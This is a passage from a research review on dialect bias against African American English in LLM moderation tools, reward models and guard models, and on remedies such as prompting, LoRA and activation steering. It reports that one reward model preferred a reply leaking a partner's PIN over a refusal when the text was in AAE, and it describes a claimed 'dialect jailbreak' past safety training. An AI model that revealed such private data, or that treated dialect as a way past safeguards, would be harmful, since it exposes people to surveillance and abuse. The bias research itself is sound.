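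Eighteen of the 19 models answered yes more often for the AAE versions, and the average gap across all models was 9.1 percentage points. For anger, all 19 did so, and the gap was 15.3 points. Harris and colleagues had recommended testing pairs that differ only in grammar. These pairs nearly meet that standard, although a few of the features are spellings or word choices. Extra swearing can't explain the gap, because none of the nine features is a swear word.

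The messages were confrontational and had no human toxicity labels, so a model might have been too harsh on the AAE version or too lenient on the other. The gap therefore isn't a difference in false positive rates. Each request also contained ten messages drawn at random from both dialects. If comparing dialects increases bias, a detector that receives one post at a time might have a smaller gap.

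Models built for moderation do badly on reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang tested four of them: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. WildGuard flagged every post that annotators considered reclaimed. Chance and Chang also tested four general models. Each system's agreement with the annotators' majority label, measured by kappa, was between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs tested, and no system scored above 0.04 on the N-word.

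About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. The comparison is harsh on some systems. WildGuard was built mainly for chatbot conversations, and the researchers counted any flag from it as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any system could match them.

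The choice of test posts can exaggerate or hide a racial gap. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When every group was tested with the same sentences, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Using the same sentences better isolates the effect of mentioning Black people, but it leaves out mistakes on reclaimed slurs, which still matter to users because platforms have to moderate those posts too.

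Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, including two current guard models, which screen text for safety. They compared eleven languages, not dialects of English. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful posts from harmless lookalikes.

No published test seems to compare a current guard model's false positive rates on AAE and white-aligned posts, using labels from people who know the dialect. Such a test should measure accuracy and consistency separately, because a model that wrongly flags both the AAE and white-aligned versions of a harmless post is consistent but inaccurate. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes this separation for language models that judge toxicity.

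### How a labelling model passes on its bias

Suppose a language model labels 1,000 white-aligned posts and 1,000 AAE posts with matching content. It calls 100 of the white-aligned posts and 191 of the AAE posts toxic, a gap as large as Törnberg's average. Engineers then train a logistic regression on these labels.

If dialect is the only input, the classifier fits the labels with an intercept of ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, and a weight of 0.75 for AAE. If the classifier also uses other words and keeps the same dialect weight, an AAE post whose other words would give it a 40% probability of being toxic gets 59%. With a 50% threshold, the platform removes the AAE post and leaves up its white-aligned equivalent.

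Okpala and Cheng's 2025 experiment on hate-speech datasets fits this explanation, since classifiers trained on labels from language models had higher false positive rates on AAE.

Combining the votes of several models probably wouldn't remove the bias, because almost all of Törnberg's models were biased in the same direction. Törnberg warns that checking a small sample against human labels may not reveal the bias either. If AAE makes up 1.4% of the data, as in the Founta dataset, a random check of 200 posts would include about three in AAE. The human labels may also share the model's bias.

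### Reward models

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer people prefer. The model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r, often with the loss

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected))))

With scores of 2 for the preferred answer and 1 for the other, the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, it is 1.31.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used grammar and spelling rules to translate all the text into AAE, then checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher. Every model was less accurate on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

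In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher when the text was in white-aligned English, but in the AAE version it gave the higher score to an answer that listed the PIN as "1234".

The researchers also compared the scores of AAE and white-aligned versions of the same text. A positive d below means a model's scores favored white-aligned English.

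| Comparison | Range of d | Models preferring white-aligned English | Models preferring AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers translated into AAE by rules | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 |
| AAE written by people | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 |
| Answers to AAE prompts, rule-based translation | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 |

Two models had no significant preference on the human-written texts. The average d across all 17 was about −0.07, so there was practically no overall preference for either dialect.

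The strong preference in the first row may partly be a response to awkward text, since AAE speakers rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at only 3 out of 5. The AAE was a translation in the rule-based test, while most of the human-written pairs matched original AAE tweets with white-aligned translations. A preference for original text over translations would therefore favour white-aligned English in the first test and AAE in the second. Mire and colleagues instead point to differences in the type of text and to the missing prompts in the human-written set, which may also have affected the scores.

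The lower accuracy is more worrying for moderation than the preference for one style, because it means the models were worse at recognising good answers. But the study includes no hate-speech task and no test of whether a reward model's bias carries over to a finished moderation model.

### Stating a race and writing in a dialect

Haq and Saldías tested whether a language model responds differently to a user who says he is Black than to one who writes in AAE. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others stated no identity but gave the instruction in AAE.

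Qwen never refused. Gemma rarely refused outright, but it often gave responses that evaded the task, such as requests for the full prompt. Each condition has about 2,200 responses.

| Prompt to Gemma | Evasive replies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black, white-aligned English | 630 | 29% |
| No stated identity, AAE | 116 | 5% |
| No stated identity, white-aligned English | 95 | 4% |

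Most of the fall in evasive replies to AAE prompts seems to come from leaving out the user's stated identity. In Haq and Saldías's control group, white-aligned prompts without a stated identity had slightly fewer evasive replies than the AAE prompts. Users who said they were white or Singaporean received an average of about 424 evasive replies per group, so stating any identity made evasion more common, and saying "Black" increased it further. Haq and Saldías instead call the low rate for AAE a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets around the model's safety training.

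The effects on tone were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for negative portrayal was 0.005 lower when the user said he was Black and 0.006 higher when he wrote in AAE, compared with the white profile in each condition. The test used only one AAE instruction, and it measured what the models wrote, not how they judged a post.

Törnberg's study has better evidence that models treat names and dialect differently when judging people. The 19 models rated people with typically Black names as hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with typically white names. But they rated people with introductions in AAE as hireable 30.5 points less often than people with the white-aligned versions. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected for names, which are easy to audit, but have mostly missed dialect.

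Telling a model which dialect it is reading has mixed effects. In Kondapally and colleagues' test, it reduced the gaps for Llama and DeepSeek when they rated one tweet at a time, but increased them for DeepSeek and GPT when they compared two tweets. Okpala and Cheng found that naming the dialect made models harsher on AAE when they judged hate speech.

### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy because it requires no training. Chance and Chang added a one-sentence exception for reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy, which raised the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed slurs from 0.45 to 0.64 but also made it more likely to miss real abuse. They instead gave the general models and Omni-Moderation definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. With these definitions, Llama 3 and WildChat generally changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.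 Chance and Chang could not adjust LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard through the prompt.

The models' explanations suggest that they repeated the definitions without applying them well. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the N-word was *derogatory*. Terms that had previously distinguished the three slurs, such as "affectionately" for the B-word, largely disappeared.

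Kondapally and colleagues told models to rate both dialects fairly. This instruction reduced the gaps in side-by-side ratings and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied with its wording and from run to run. They did not test it on hate speech.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper by leaving the original weights W unchanged and training two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

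new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many.

Kondapally and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on their paired tweets. After training, the gap in rudeness, the trait closest to toxicity, grew when the model rated tweets separately and shrank when it compared them. The introduction of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but the results section describes larger gaps for both when tweets were rated separately.

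Finding suitable pairs is another obstacle, because AAE written by language models differs from real AAE. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to write tweets in the dialect. Gemma 2 left out "is" or "are", as in "he tired", in about 98 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with 255 in real tweets. Fine-tuning on such text would give a model fewer examples of a common feature of the dialect.

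### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's internal vectors at run time, without training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* runs 7,000 pairs of AAE and white-aligned texts through each model and averages the differences between their vectors. Scaling this average to length 1 gives a direction v that points from white-aligned English towards AAE.

They then looked for the layers that most affected the model's choice of dialect. They added noise to the AAE words, restored the original vectors one layer at a time, and picked the four layers whose restoration most increased the model's preference for continuing in AAE. In those layers, they changed each vector as follows:

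new vector = old vector + β × w × v

where β sets the overall strength and w gives more influence to more important layers.

The main goal was to make models continue AAE text in AAE. Steering raised the share of matching choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for LoRA. The researchers also tested sentiment labeling, which is closer to hate-speech detection, by measuring how often a model gave the same label (positive, negative or neutral) to both versions of a tweet.

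| Model | Unchanged | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 78% | 86% |
| Phi-3 | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| Mistral | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 55% | 57% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 56% | 65% |

The side effects were mostly small. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose by less than 5% on white-aligned English for five models, but by 19% for Phi-3. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by at most 2.5 points. Steering requires access to a model's internal vectors, so a platform can't use it on a model it can reach only through a company's website or programming interface.

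DeepSeek-R1 and Llama often gave different labels even to two AAE versions of the same tweet, so they seem to be sensitive to rewording in general. Some of the original disagreement was therefore not dialect bias. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, since a model that labeled every tweet neutral would have 100% agreement.

No published study seems to have tested steering against dialect bias in hate-speech detection, where it could backfire. The added vector makes the model process all text more as if it were AAE. If the model associates AAE with toxicity, steering could raise the toxicity scores of harmless posts in both dialects. The gap between the dialects would then shrink because the platform was wrongly removing more white-aligned posts.
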